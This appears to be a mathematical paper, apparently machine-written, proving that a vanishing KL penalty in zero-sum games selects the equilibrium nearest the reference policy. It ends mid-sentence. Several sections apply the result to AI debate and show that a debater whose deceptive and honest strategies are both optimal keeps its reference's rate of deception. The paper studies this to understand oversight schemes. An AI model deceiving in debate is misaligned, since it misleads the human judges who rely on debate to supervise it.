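# Which Nash equilibrium a vanishing KL penalty selects in zero-sum games

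## Zero-sum games with many optimal strategies, and the KL penalty

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Examples include two-player poker and any training scheme that sets two AI systems against each other and rewards the winner. Solving such a game means finding a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Many zero-sum games have a range of equilibria, in which the players behave differently but receive the same payoffs. People who train language models on games usually add a KL penalty, which grows as a model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. A game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. As the penalty shrinks to zero, that equilibrium approaches one of the original game's equilibria, and which one depends on the reference model.

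### Value and optimal strategies

Any finite two-player zero-sum game can be written as a matrix A. Player 1 picks a row i, player 2 picks a column j, and player 2 pays player 1 A_ij. Either player may randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's actions. If player 1 uses x and player 2 uses y, player 1's expected payoff is x'Ay, the sum of x_i A_ij y_j over all rows and columns.

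When player 1 plays x, the entries of x'A are the expected payoffs to player 1 against each column. A mixture of columns gives a weighted average of these entries, so x guarantees player 1 the smallest of them. Player 1 wants the x with the highest guarantee. Player 2 wants the y that puts the lowest ceiling on player 1's payoff, where the ceiling is the largest entry of Ay. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the highest guarantee equals the lowest ceiling. This common number is the value of the game, v. A strategy is optimal if it guarantees its player the value.

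Player 1's optimal strategies are therefore the vectors x for which no x_i is negative, the x_i add up to one, and no entry of x'A is below v. These conditions are linear and finite in number, and the region they define is bounded, so it is a convex polytope, which may be a single point, a segment, a polygon or something of higher dimension. It is convex because if two strategies each earn at least v against every column, so does any mixture of the two. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, already took it as known that the solutions form a convex polyhedron. A player's optimal set is the polytope of all that player's optimal strategies.

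Let x be any optimal strategy for player 1 and y any optimal strategy for player 2. Then x guarantees x'Ay ≥ v and y guarantees x'Ay ≤ v, so the payoff is exactly v. Player 1 cannot get more than v against y, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below v against x, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Games that are not zero-sum can lack this property. When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide.

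The simplest game with more than one optimal strategy has two identical rows. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) uses the version with a single column and a payoff of 0 in both rows, so every mixed strategy of player 1 is optimal. If the rows are labelled "tell the truth" and "lie", a player who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one who tosses a coin all earn the game's value, 0. An observer who knows the value and knows that the player achieves it still can't tell which of these strategies the player is using.

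Moon also gives a game in which the opponent has something to decide:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If player 1 plays row 1 with probability p, its expected payoffs against the three columns are p, 1 − p and 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee at most 1/4, and every p from 1/4 to 3/4 is optimal because it guarantees that much. Player 2's only optimal strategy is column 3. Player 1's optimal strategies can earn different payoffs if player 2 plays suboptimally. For example, against column 1, p = 3/4 earns 3/4 and p = 1/4 earns 1/4. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared the equilibria that standard solvers reach in six small games and found that the choice among them affected results against flawed opponents, but by less than 0.02.

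### Where several optimal strategies come from

Most matrices have no such segment. Moon notes that the game has a single equilibrium if the entries of A come from a continuous distribution. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (Viossat, 2009) credits this result to Bohnenblust and colleagues in 1950.

Counting equations shows why. Take an equilibrium in which each player uses every action that appears in any of their optimal strategies, say k rows and l columns. All k rows must earn exactly v against y, which gives k equations. The unknowns are v and player 2's l probabilities, which sum to one, so there are l free quantities. If k is larger than l, the equations have a solution only for special payoffs. The same count with the players exchanged rules out l larger than k. Outside these special cases, k equals l, and a square system of equations determines both strategies.

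Moon's game has k = 2 and l = 1, and the coincidence is that column 3 contains 1/4 twice. Changing the lower 1/4 slightly replaces player 1's segment of optimal strategies with a single one. If it is 0.26, the optimal strategy has p ≈ 0.257, close to the left end of the old segment. If it is 0.24, the optimal strategy has p ≈ 0.752, beyond the right end.

Multiple equilibria can easily arise in real games because their payoffs are not drawn at random. When a referee declares only a winner and a loser, the payoff matrix contains just two distinct numbers, so many entries are tied. Equivalent moves also create ties, since two wordings of one argument that lead to the same verdict give identical rows. Leal built several of the test games by adding "safe" actions whose payoff is exactly the game's value whatever the opponent does.

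Games with several turns can have ties for another reason. A strategy in such a game gives an instruction for every position, including positions that never arise. As *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) points out, only the instructions at reachable positions affect behaviour. Two strategies that differ only at a position the player's own earlier moves rule out have identical rows in the payoff matrix. A player can also vary the instructions at positions that the opponent's good play rules out, as long as the opponent has no reason to steer towards them. Optimal strategies can also differ in moves that players actually make. Leal describes a one-parameter family of equilibria in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, that differ in how often the first player bluffs. All of them are worth −1/18 to the first player.

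Even if a learning method reliably reaches the optimal set, we therefore can't tell which strategy in the set it will settle on, or whether it will settle at all. Moon proves that fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the opponent has played each action, never settles on one strategy in some games of this kind.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a strategy x and a reference ρ over the same actions it is

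KL(x‖ρ) = Σ x_i log(x_i / ρ_i),

with natural logarithms, where an action with x_i = 0 contributes nothing. The divergence is zero if x = ρ and positive otherwise. The order of the two arguments matters: for x = (0.5, 0.5) and ρ = (0.9, 0.1), KL(x‖ρ) is about 0.51 and KL(ρ‖x) about 0.37. If x uses an action to which ρ gives probability zero, KL(x‖ρ) is infinite, so a player who pays the penalty will never take up such an action. A reference with full support, one that gives every action positive probability, avoids this problem.

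Entropy, H(x) = −Σ x_i log x_i, measures how spread out a strategy is. It ranges from zero for a strategy that always plays one action to log n for the uniform strategy over n actions. When ρ_i = 1/n, the divergence equals log n − H(x), so penalizing divergence from the uniform strategy is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

With language models, the reference policy is typically the pretrained or fine-tuned model from which training on the game starts. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two reasons to stay near it. The model that predicts human preferences may be more accurate on responses like the reference's, and the trainers may already know that the reference is safe.

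Let ρ be player 1's reference and σ player 2's. The penalized game has the payoff

x'Ay − τ KL(x‖ρ) + τ KL(y‖σ).

Player 1 maximizes this and player 2 minimizes it, so each player is penalized for their own divergence. The weight τ > 0 is the temperature, in the same units as the payoffs. The equilibrium of this game is the regularized equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same payoff for a game between two language-model policies that share a reference.

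To find player 1's best response, hold y fixed and write u_i for the expected payoff of row i, which is entry i of Ay. Define

x*_i = ρ_i exp(u_i/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ_k exp(u_k/τ).

Solving this for u_i and substituting gives

Σ x_i u_i − τ KL(x‖ρ) = τ log Z − τ KL(x‖x*).

The first term on the right does not involve x, and the second vanishes only at x = x*. Hence x* is the single best response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses this identity in its mirror form, for a player who minimizes. Both players respond in this way at the regularized equilibrium, so

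x_i ∝ ρ_i exp((Ay)_i / τ) and y_j ∝ σ_j exp(−(x'A)_j / τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the constants make the probabilities add up to one. These are the softmax fixed-point equations. They have to hold together, since each player's strategy appears in the other's equation.

Odds are easier to read than probabilities:

log(x_i / x_k) = log(ρ_i / ρ_k) + [(Ay)_i − (Ay)_k] / τ.

If one row earns τ more than another, the odds of playing it over the other are e (about 2.72) times what they are under the reference. The formula depends on payoffs and temperature only through their ratio. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) point out in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that, when the reference is uniform, a careful player in a low-stakes game can therefore behave identically to a careless player in a high-stakes game. Whether a temperature of 0.1 is small or large depends on the scale of the payoffs.

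An equilibrium of the penalized game exists by the standard minimax theorem, because the payoff is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. The usual explanation of its uniqueness is that the KL terms make the concavity and convexity strict. The algebra behind this is short. Suppose (x, y) and (z, w) both solve the equations. Subtract player 1's equations for the two solutions, multiply each by x_i − z_i and add up; the normalizing constants drop out because both strategies sum to one. Doing the same for player 2 gives the second line:

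τ Σ (x_i − z_i) log(x_i / z_i) = (x − z)'A(y − w)

τ Σ (y_j − w_j) log(y_j / w_j) = −(x − z)'A(y − w)

When the two lines are added, the right-hand sides cancel. No term on the left can be negative, since x_i − z_i and log(x_i / z_i) always have the same sign. Every term must therefore be zero, so the two solutions coincide. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses the same cancellation in a proof about learning such games from recorded data. At τ = 0 the left-hand sides disappear, so the argument no longer shows that the solutions coincide. This is expected, because the unpenalized game may have many equilibria.

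With uniform references, the regularized equilibrium is the logit quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 as a model of imperfect players. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, describe it as the outcome when Gumbel-distributed noise disturbs the payoffs. Some authors use the name for other references as well. At very high temperatures, the players follow their references. Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, note that any limit of logit equilibria as the temperature goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. The odds formula extends this to every reference with full support. If a row's payoff stays a fixed amount g below the best row's, its odds shrink like exp(−g/τ), so its probability goes to zero.

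### Debate as a zero-sum game

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner, and each model maximizes its own probability of winning. Irving and colleagues hope that both models try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. This hope rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives each debater a finite set of strategies and lets a verifier award one debater a payoff between −1 and 1 and the other its negative. This is a matrix game in which the rows are one debater's strategies, the columns are the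 other's, and each entry is the average award. The paper counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts.

A condition on every equilibrium is hard to meet when the payoffs come from verdicts. Suppose a judge reaches the same verdict on an honest and a deceptive answer, whatever the other debater replies. The two rows are then identical, so their payoffs cancel in the odds formula and the debater follows the reference at every temperature. If the reference deceives 30% of the time, the debater also deceives 30% of the time in the limit.

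Usually the rows differ somewhere. An honest and a deceptive strategy may both be optimal and yet earn different amounts against a reply that the opponent makes only because of the penalty. As the temperature falls, the opponent makes that reply less often and the gap between the two payoffs closes. But the formula divides the gap by the temperature, which is also falling, so the ratio need not go to zero. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) says that in the limit the debaters play the equilibrium nearest the reference in KL divergence, which may be either strategy or a mixture of the two. Leal offers the corresponding claim about standard solvers as a conjecture with strong experimental support.

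## Proving which equilibrium the limit selects

The odds formula alone doesn't determine the limit, because it divides a payoff gap by a temperature and both shrink to zero. A short argument avoids this problem by comparing the regularized equilibrium directly with the equilibria of the original game, without requiring the rate at which the gap closes.

### The theorem

In a closed convex set of strategies, exactly one strategy has the smallest KL divergence from a given full-support reference ρ. At least one minimizer exists because the divergence is continuous and the set is closed and bounded. If there were two, the strategy halfway between them would also belong to the set, since the set is convex, and would have a smaller divergence than either, since KL(x‖ρ) is strictly convex in x. The minimizer is called the KL projection, or I-projection, of the reference onto the set.

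The theorem applies when the references ρ and σ are fixed and have full support, and both players use the same temperature τ. As τ goes to zero, player 1's strategy in the regularized equilibrium converges to the KL projection of ρ onto player 1's optimal set, and player 2's strategy converges to the KL projection of σ onto player 2's optimal set.

In Moon's three-column game, player 1 plays optimally by choosing row 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. If player 1's reference strategy gives row 1 probability 0.6, the reference is already optimal, and the limit is 0.6. If the reference gives row 1 probability 0.9, the limit is 3/4, the nearest end of that range.

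Player 2's reference σ has no effect on player 1's limit. At a positive temperature, σ does affect player 1's strategy, because it influences how player 2 plays and player 1 responds to that play.

### The proof

Write x_τ and y_τ for the two strategies in the regularized equilibrium. Let z be any optimal strategy of player 1 in the original game and w any optimal strategy of player 2. Against y_τ, player 1 does at least as well with x_τ as with z after paying the penalty:

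x_τ'Ay_τ − τ KL(x_τ‖ρ) ≥ z'Ay_τ − τ KL(z‖ρ).

Player 2 wants the payoff to be low, and does at least as well with y_τ as with w:

x_τ'Ay_τ + τ KL(y_τ‖σ) ≤ x_τ'Aw + τ KL(w‖σ).

Each inequality leaves out the other player's penalty, which is the same on both sides. Rearranging them gives

τ [KL(x_τ‖ρ) − KL(z‖ρ)] ≤ x_τ'Ay_τ − z'Ay_τ

τ [KL(y_τ‖σ) − KL(w‖σ)] ≤ x_τ'Aw − x_τ'Ay_τ

When we add these two lines, x_τ'Ay_τ cancels and the right-hand side becomes x_τ'Aw − z'Ay_τ. Because z is optimal, it earns at least v against any strategy, including y_τ. Because w is optimal, it holds player 1 to at most v, even when player 1 uses x_τ. So z'Ay_τ ≥ v ≥ x_τ'Aw, and the right-hand side is at most zero. Dividing by τ leaves

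KL(x_τ‖ρ) + KL(y_τ‖σ) ≤ KL(z‖ρ) + KL(w‖σ).

At every temperature, the two players' combined divergence from their references is no larger than that of any equilibrium of the original game.

The next step is to show that the limit is an equilibrium. Mixed strategies form a closed and bounded set, so any sequence of temperatures going to zero has a subsequence along which x_τ and y_τ converge to some x̄ and ȳ. By the odds formula, an action that stays worse than a player's best action loses all its probability in the limit. Therefore x̄ and ȳ form a Nash equilibrium.

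Both strategies are then optimal. The payoff x̄'Aȳ is the most that player 1 can earn against ȳ, so it is at least v. It is also the least that player 1 can earn by playing x̄, so it is at most v. It therefore equals v, which means that x̄ guarantees player 1 at least v and ȳ limits player 1 to at most v.

With full-support references the divergences are continuous, so the bound carries over to the limit:

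KL(x̄‖ρ) + KL(ȳ‖σ) ≤ KL(z‖ρ) + KL(w‖σ).

Any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other, so we may set w = ȳ and vary z alone. Then KL(x̄‖ρ) ≤ KL(z‖ρ) for every optimal z, so x̄ is the KL projection of ρ onto player 1's set of optimal strategies. Setting z = x̄ and varying w proves the same for player 2. Every convergent subsequence therefore has the same limit, so (x_τ, y_τ) converges to (x̄, ȳ) as τ goes to zero.

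The proof requires the reference policies to have full support so that the KL divergences stay finite. Suppose a player in matching pennies has a reference that always plays heads. Putting any probability on tails would make the penalty infinite, so the player plays heads at every positive temperature and loses to an opponent who exploits this. The limit is therefore not an equilibrium of the original game.

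The requirement of a common temperature can be relaxed. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, a 2021 paper, gives each player a separate penalty weight. If player 1 pays aτ and player 2 pays bτ, with a and b fixed, the bound becomes

a KL(x_τ‖ρ) + b KL(y_τ‖σ) ≤ a KL(z‖ρ) + b KL(w‖σ).

The last step still separates the players, so the limit is the same. If the ratio of player 2's weight to player 1's instead goes to zero, the argument identifies only player 1's limit.

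Adding up the players' conditions also works with more than two players. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same step to prove that the regularized equilibrium is unique in certain networks of players whose payoffs sum to zero.

### Which actions survive

The limit is an optimal strategy, so it gives probability zero to any action that no optimal strategy uses. It gives every other action positive probability.

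To see this, let x̂ be the KL projection of ρ, and suppose that it never plays action i although some optimal strategy z does. The mixture (1 − ε)x̂ + εz is also optimal, because the optimal set is convex. Action i now contributes

ε z_i log(ε z_i / ρ_i)

to the divergence. For small ε this is negative, and its size is roughly z_i ε log(1/ε). The actions that x̂ already played change the divergence by at most a constant times ε. As ε shrinks, log(1/ε) grows without bound, so for a small enough ε the reduction outweighs any increase. The mixture is then closer to the reference than x̂, which contradicts the choice of x̂. In terms of calculus, the slope of t log(t/ρ_i) is log(t/ρ_i) + 1, which goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero.

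For example, suppose two rows are both optimal and the reference plays them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Always playing row 1 has a divergence of about 0.0101 from the reference. Moving 0.001 of probability to row 2 reduces the divergence to about 0.0067.

A reference with full support therefore affects only the proportions of the surviving actions, not which ones survive. If an honest row and a deceptive row are both optimal, the limit always mixes them. The limit could be the honest row alone only if the reference gave the deceptive row probability zero.

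### The form of the limit

The survival result makes it possible to write down a formula for x̂. Drop the rows that no optimal strategy uses. Among the remaining rows, x̂ minimizes KL(x‖ρ) subject to two kinds of constraint: the probabilities sum to one, and (x'A)_j is at least v for every column j. The requirement that no probability be negative plays no role, since every remaining row has positive probability at the minimum. Lagrange's method, with a multiplier μ for the sum and a multiplier λ_j ≥ 0 for each column, gives

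log(x̂_i / ρ_i) + 1 = μ + Σ_j λ_j A_ij.

Taking exponentials,

x̂_i ∝ ρ_i exp(Σ_j λ_j A_ij) on the surviving rows.

The limit is thus the reference with some rows removed and the rest reweighted, or tilted, towards rows that do well against particular columns. A column's multiplier is zero if x̂ earns more than v against it. If the reference is still optimal after we remove the unused rows and rescale, no tilt is needed.

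Against any optimal strategy of player 2, no row earns more than v. An optimal mixture of rows earns v on average, so each row in the mixture must earn exactly v. All surviving rows therefore earn the same in the limit, so it may seem puzzling that the tilt gives some of them more probability at the expense of others.

By the odds formula, the log odds of two rows equal their log odds under the reference plus the payoff gap between them divided by τ. For two surviving rows, the log odds converge to a finite number because both rows keep positive probability, so the gap must shrink at least as fast as τ. The gap would be zero if y_τ were optimal, so it comes entirely from player 2's departure from optimal play. A gap of order τ vanishes in the limit, but dividing it by τ leaves a finite change in the log odds. Player 2's strategy may shift by more than order τ in directions that change the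 payoffs of all surviving rows equally, since such shifts cancel in the odds.

Moon's game shows how this happens. Let player 1's reference play row 1 with probability 0.9, and let player 2's reference be uniform. The reference's odds of row 1 over row 2 are 9 to 1, and the odds at the limit are 3 to 1, so something must divide the odds by three. Column 2 is the binding constraint, because it pays player 1 exactly the value when row 1 has probability 3/4. It pays 1 in row 2 and 0 in row 1, so λ_2 = log 3, or about 1.10. Solving the fixed-point equations at three temperatures gives:

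| Temperature | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 2 | Probability of column 2 divided by temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.611 | 0.196 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 0.0132 | 1.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.743 | 0.00113 | 1.13 |
| Limit | 0.750 | 0 | 1.10 |

Player 2's only optimal strategy is column 3, so the probability of column 2 goes to 0 as τ does. But while τ is positive, column 2 still gives row 2 an advantage of about 1.10τ, so player 1's probability of playing row 1 converges to 3/4 instead of 0.9.

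### The maximum-entropy case

With a uniform reference, each player's limit is their highest-entropy optimal strategy, because that is the one nearest the reference. Together, the two limits form the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In Moon's game, player 1 chooses the two rows with equal probability at this equilibrium.

The maximum-entropy strategy needn't lie in the middle of the optimal set. One of Leal's test games has three rows, and the optimal strategies of its first player are (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), with p anywhere from 0 to 1/3. The following payoffs produce the same set:

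| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 |

The value is 0, and player 2's only optimal strategy is to play each column half the time. Let s = λ_1 − λ_2. The exponential form gives the rows weights e^(2s), e^(−s) and 1. Row 2 must be twice as likely as row 1, so e^(−3s) = 2 and s is about −0.231. The weights are then about 0.630, 1.260 and 1, and normalizing them gives p ≈ 0.218. Leal reports the same maximum-entropy value for the test game. The midpoint of the segment is about 0.167.

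Here the tilt comes from columns that player 2 does use in the limit. At a low temperature τ, player 2 plays column 2 more often than column 1, by about 0.231τ. This bias favours row 2 over row 1 just enough to keep their probabilities in the ratio two to one.

### The careless opponent

A shift in the opponent's play can also be too small to leave any tilt. Consider a debater who can be honest or deceptive against an opponent who can be careless or careful:

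| | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive | 0 | 0 |

The value of the game is 0, because a careful opponent holds the debater to 0 whatever the debater does, and no payoff is negative. Every mixture of honesty and deception guarantees the debater that value, so every mixture is optimal. The opponent's only optimal strategy is to be careful. Honesty weakly dominates deception, meaning that it never earns less and sometimes earns more.

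Every strategy is optimal for the debater, so the limit selects the one nearest to the reference, which is the reference itself. A debater whose reference is deceptive 30% of the time is therefore deceptive 30% of the time in the limit, no matter how much better honesty does against careless opponents.

We can watch the advantage disappear. Let the debater's reference be honest with probability 0.7, and let the opponent's reference be careless half the time. The regularized equilibrium is then:

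| Temperature | Probability of honesty | Probability of a careless opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.177 |
| 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.702 | 0.0009 |
| 0.05 | 0.700 | below 0.000001 |

At moderate temperatures, the opponent is careless often enough to make the debater more honest than the reference. This effect disappears as the temperature τ goes to zero. Carelessness lowers the opponent's payoff by about 0.7, the probability that the debater is honest, so at low temperatures the opponent is careless with probability roughly exp(−0.7/τ). This probability goes to zero far faster than τ, so the debater's payoff gap divided by τ also goes to zero.

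This also explains the difference from Moon's game. There the reference lies outside the optimal set, and in the limit player 1's strategy lets player 2 play column 2 without losing any payoff. Column 2 can then keep a probability of order τ. In the careless-opponent game, carelessness still lowers the opponent's payoff in the limit, so its multiplier is zero and the limit needs no tilt. Giving the opponent a much more careless reference wouldn't change this, because it would multiply the odds of carelessness by a constant, and the exponential factor would still send them to zero.

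Some refinements of Nash equilibrium do rule out dominated strategies such as deception here, and a modified penalty can select the equilibria that satisfy them. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for one such refinement.

### Linear programming and the history of the principle

The idea that a vanishing entropy penalty selects a projection is much older than its use in game solving. Leal and *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), which studies maximum-entropy selection in games, both cite Imre Csiszár's 1975 paper on the geometry of KL divergence, which he called I-divergence. A central fact of this geometry resembles Pythagoras's theorem. If x̂ is the projection of ρ onto a convex set, then every z in the set satisfies

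KL(z‖ρ) ≥ KL(z‖x̂) + KL(x̂‖ρ).

In a game, this means that any other optimal strategy z is farther from the reference than the selected one by at least KL(z‖x̂).

Related work studies linear programming, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) traces the penalty for general linear programs to Fang in 1992, and its connection with KL projection to Brègman in 1967. The penalized problem minimizes c'x − τH(x), where c contains the coefficients of the linear function, H is the entropy, and τ corresponds to the temperature. Cominetti and San Martín proved in 1994 that, under mild conditions, its solution approaches an optimal solution of the original program exponentially fast as 1/τ grows. They worked mainly with the dual problem, where the penalty takes an exponential form. Weed gave a simpler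 proof with explicit constants.

Weed's main results bound the distance from the penalized solution to the set of optimal solutions, without identifying a point in that set. But one of the preliminary steps nearly settles the matter. Let x_τ now denote the penalized solution and z any optimal solution of the linear program. Since x_τ minimizes the penalized cost,

c'x_τ − c'z ≤ τ [H(x_τ) − H(z)].

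The left-hand side can't be negative, because z has the lowest cost. So x_τ has at least as much entropy as every optimal solution, at every temperature. The compactness argument from the proof above then shows that the limit is the optimal solution with the highest entropy.

A zero-sum matrix game can also be written as a linear program that chooses x and a number t to maximize t, subject to (x'A)_j ≥ t for every column j. Leal argues on this basis that selection in matrix games is what we would expect from the linear-programming result. The conclusion is correct, but the linear-programming result does not apply exactly as stated.

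One obstacle is that the linear program has a single objective, while the regularized game penalizes both players. Subtracting τ KL(x‖ρ) from t in the program gives a game that penalizes only player 1, so player 2 always picks the column that is worst for player 1. The one-line argument works for that game and gives the same limit. When player 2 is also penalized, player 1 faces the payoffs Ay_τ, which change with the temperature. An optimal strategy z may then earn less than x_τ does against y_τ, so player 1's inequality alone no longer guarantees that KL(x_τ‖ρ) is at most KL(z‖ρ).

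The bound can fail for a single player. In the careless-opponent game at temperature 0.5, the debater's divergence from the reference is about 0.012, although the reference is optimal and has divergence zero. The bound on the sum still holds because the opponent's divergence is about 0.226, compared with 0.693 for always being careful. The proof therefore has to add the two players' inequalities before drawing any conclusion about either player.

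A further problem is that Weed writes the constraints as equations and takes the entropy of every variable. Putting a game in this form requires an extra variable for each column, equal to the amount by which (x'A)_j exceeds t, so the penalty includes the entropy of these variables too. For the careless-opponent game, this version selects the equilibrium in which honesty has probability 0.45, whereas the regularized game with a uniform reference selects the one in which it has probability 0.5.

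Potential games are closer to linear programming, because one shared function captures every player's incentives. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) adds a small regularizing term to such a function to make its maximum unique, and bounds how far the original function's value at the resulting equilibrium falls below its maximum. A zero-sum game generally has no such shared function, because one player wants to raise the payoff and the other wants to lower it.

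### Tikhonov regularization and mean-field games

Tikhonov regularization does handle opposing players. It adds a small multiple of a function φ to a problem with many solutions and lets the multiple shrink to zero. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) restates the classical result that the regularized equilibrium converges to the equilibrium that is best according to φ. In the most common version, φ is proportional to the squared length of the solution. For this case, *A regularized variance-reduced modified extragradient method for stochastic hierarchical games* (2023) proves that the regularized solution is never longer than any solution of the original problem. The KL bound in the proof above corresponds to that result.

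Not every theorem of this kind covers the KL divergence. For example, *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games* (2012) gives an equilibrium selection result that requires the slope of φ to change at a bounded rate. The KL divergence violates this condition because its slope is infinite at zero probability.

The closest published result to the selection theorem concerns mean-field games, which model a large population whose members each face a cost that depends on how the whole population behaves. *Kullback-Leibler Mirror-Prox for Measure-Valued Variational Inequalities and Mean-Field Equilibria* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) adds a KL penalty toward a full-support reference and proves that, as the penalty vanishes, the population converges to the equilibrium with the smallest divergence from the reference, provided that this minimizer exists, is unique and has finite divergence.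 As in the proof above, the argument compares the regularized solution with the selected equilibrium, removes the cost terms, bounds the divergence and finishes with compactness.

To remove the cost terms they assume that costs are monotone. If the population moves from one distribution μ to another distribution ν, the actions that gain members must not, on balance, become cheaper relative to those that lose members. In symbols, if J(μ) lists the cost of each action when the population plays μ, then the sum over actions of

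[J(μ)_i − J(ν)_i] (μ_i − ν_i)

is never negative. In a zero-sum game the corresponding sum over both players is exactly zero, since one player's contribution cancels the other's.

The mean-field theorem applies directly to a zero-sum game if both players have the same reference and the game is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players' roles reverses the sign of the payoff. We can then treat the players' common strategy as a population μ that plays against itself, where row i has cost −(Aμ)_i. The regularized equilibria of the game and the population satisfy the same equation. Games that are not symmetric, or whose players have different references, need the two-player proof.

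Bayraktar and colleagues also allow a continuous range of actions, which they approximate with a grid of spacing h. The spacing must shrink faster than the penalty weight, because the error from the grid enters their bound divided by that weight. They show that errors in solving the regularized problem must likewise be small compared with the penalty. The same holds in a matrix game. If each player could still gain up to r by deviating from an approximate regularized equilibrium, the two inequalities in the proof each loosen by r, and the bound becomes

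KL(x_τ‖ρ) + KL(y_τ‖σ) ≤ KL(z‖ρ) + KL(w‖σ) + 2r/τ.

An error of 0.01 may be negligible in payoffs, but at a temperature of 0.001 it adds 20 to the right-hand side of the bound, which then barely constrains which equilibrium the players are near.

The argument fails without monotonicity. Bayraktar and colleagues note that a large enough penalty can still stabilize a non-monotone problem, but their proof doesn't extend to a vanishing penalty. Suppose the two drivers who must choose a side of the road each receive 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and both references are uniform. At every temperature below 1/2, the regularized game has three equilibria: one in which both drivers favour the left, one in which both favour the right, and one in which each chooses either side with equal probability. As the temperature goes to zero, these approach three different equilibria of the original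 game, so the penalty no longer selects just one.

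## Working out the selected equilibrium of a given game

The selection theorem lets us find the limit from the payoff matrix and the two references alone, without training anything. The calculation has five steps:

1. Solve a linear program for the value of the game.
2. Describe both players' optimal sets.
3. List the actions that appear in at least one optimal strategy.
4. Project each player's reference onto that player's optimal set.
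5. Solve the regularized game at several falling temperatures and compare the results with the projection.

### The value and the optimal sets

As in the previous section, player 1's linear program finds the strategy x with the highest guarantee t. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) pairs it with player 2's program, which minimizes an upper bound on the row payoffs. The two programs are duals, so a standard solver that solves one also solves the other. It returns the value v and one optimal strategy for each player.

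Replacing t with v in the constraints (x'A)_j ≥ t gives player 1's whole optimal set, and the same change to player 2's program gives player 2's. In a small game, it also helps to know the corners of these sets. The survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* gives Shapley and Snow's 1950 rule for finding them. For each invertible square submatrix of A, one looks for the mixture of its rows that has payoff v against each of its columns, and the mixture of its columns that has payoff v against each of its rows. If both mixtures are optimal in the full game, they are corners of the two optimal sets, and every corner arises in this way.

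In Moon's game, the two ends of player 1's segment are p = 1/4, from both rows with columns 1 and 3, and p = 3/4, from both rows with columns 2 and 3. The rule requires a nonzero value, which we can always get by adding a constant to every payoff. This shifts the value by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies unchanged.

Shapley and colleagues prove a relation that can be used to check for mistakes at this stage. The number of actions that appear in at least one of a player's optimal strategies, minus the dimension of that player's optimal set, is the same for both players. In Moon's game, player 1's optimal strategies use two rows and form a one-dimensional set, and player 2's only optimal strategy uses one column and has dimension 0, so the difference is 1 for both players.

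### Which actions an optimal strategy can use

A solver may return a corner of the optimal set, so its output doesn't show which actions survive. In the careless-opponent game, it may return "always deceive", although honesty is optimal too. An action belongs to some optimal strategy exactly when it is a best response to every optimal strategy of the opponent. Shapley and colleagues proved this for matrix games. Goldman and Tucker proved the corresponding property of linear programs, called strict complementarity, in 1956.

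Every row that an optimal strategy of player 1 uses earns exactly v against every optimal strategy of player 2. So if row i earns less than v against some optimal y, no optimal strategy of player 1 uses row i, even if the row earns v against other optimal strategies of player 2. This is one half of the test.

The careless-opponent game illustrates this with the roles exchanged. If the debater always deceives, carelessness doesn't change the opponent's payoff. But always being honest is also optimal for the debater, and against that strategy carelessness lowers the opponent's payoff by 1. That strategy alone shows that an optimal opponent is never careless.

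The converse needs linear programming duality. Suppose that row i earns v against every optimal strategy of player 2. Then v is the minimum of (Ay)_i over all strategies y that satisfy (Ay)_k ≤ v for every row k. Duality supplies multipliers μ_k ≥ 0, one for each of these constraints, such that for every column j

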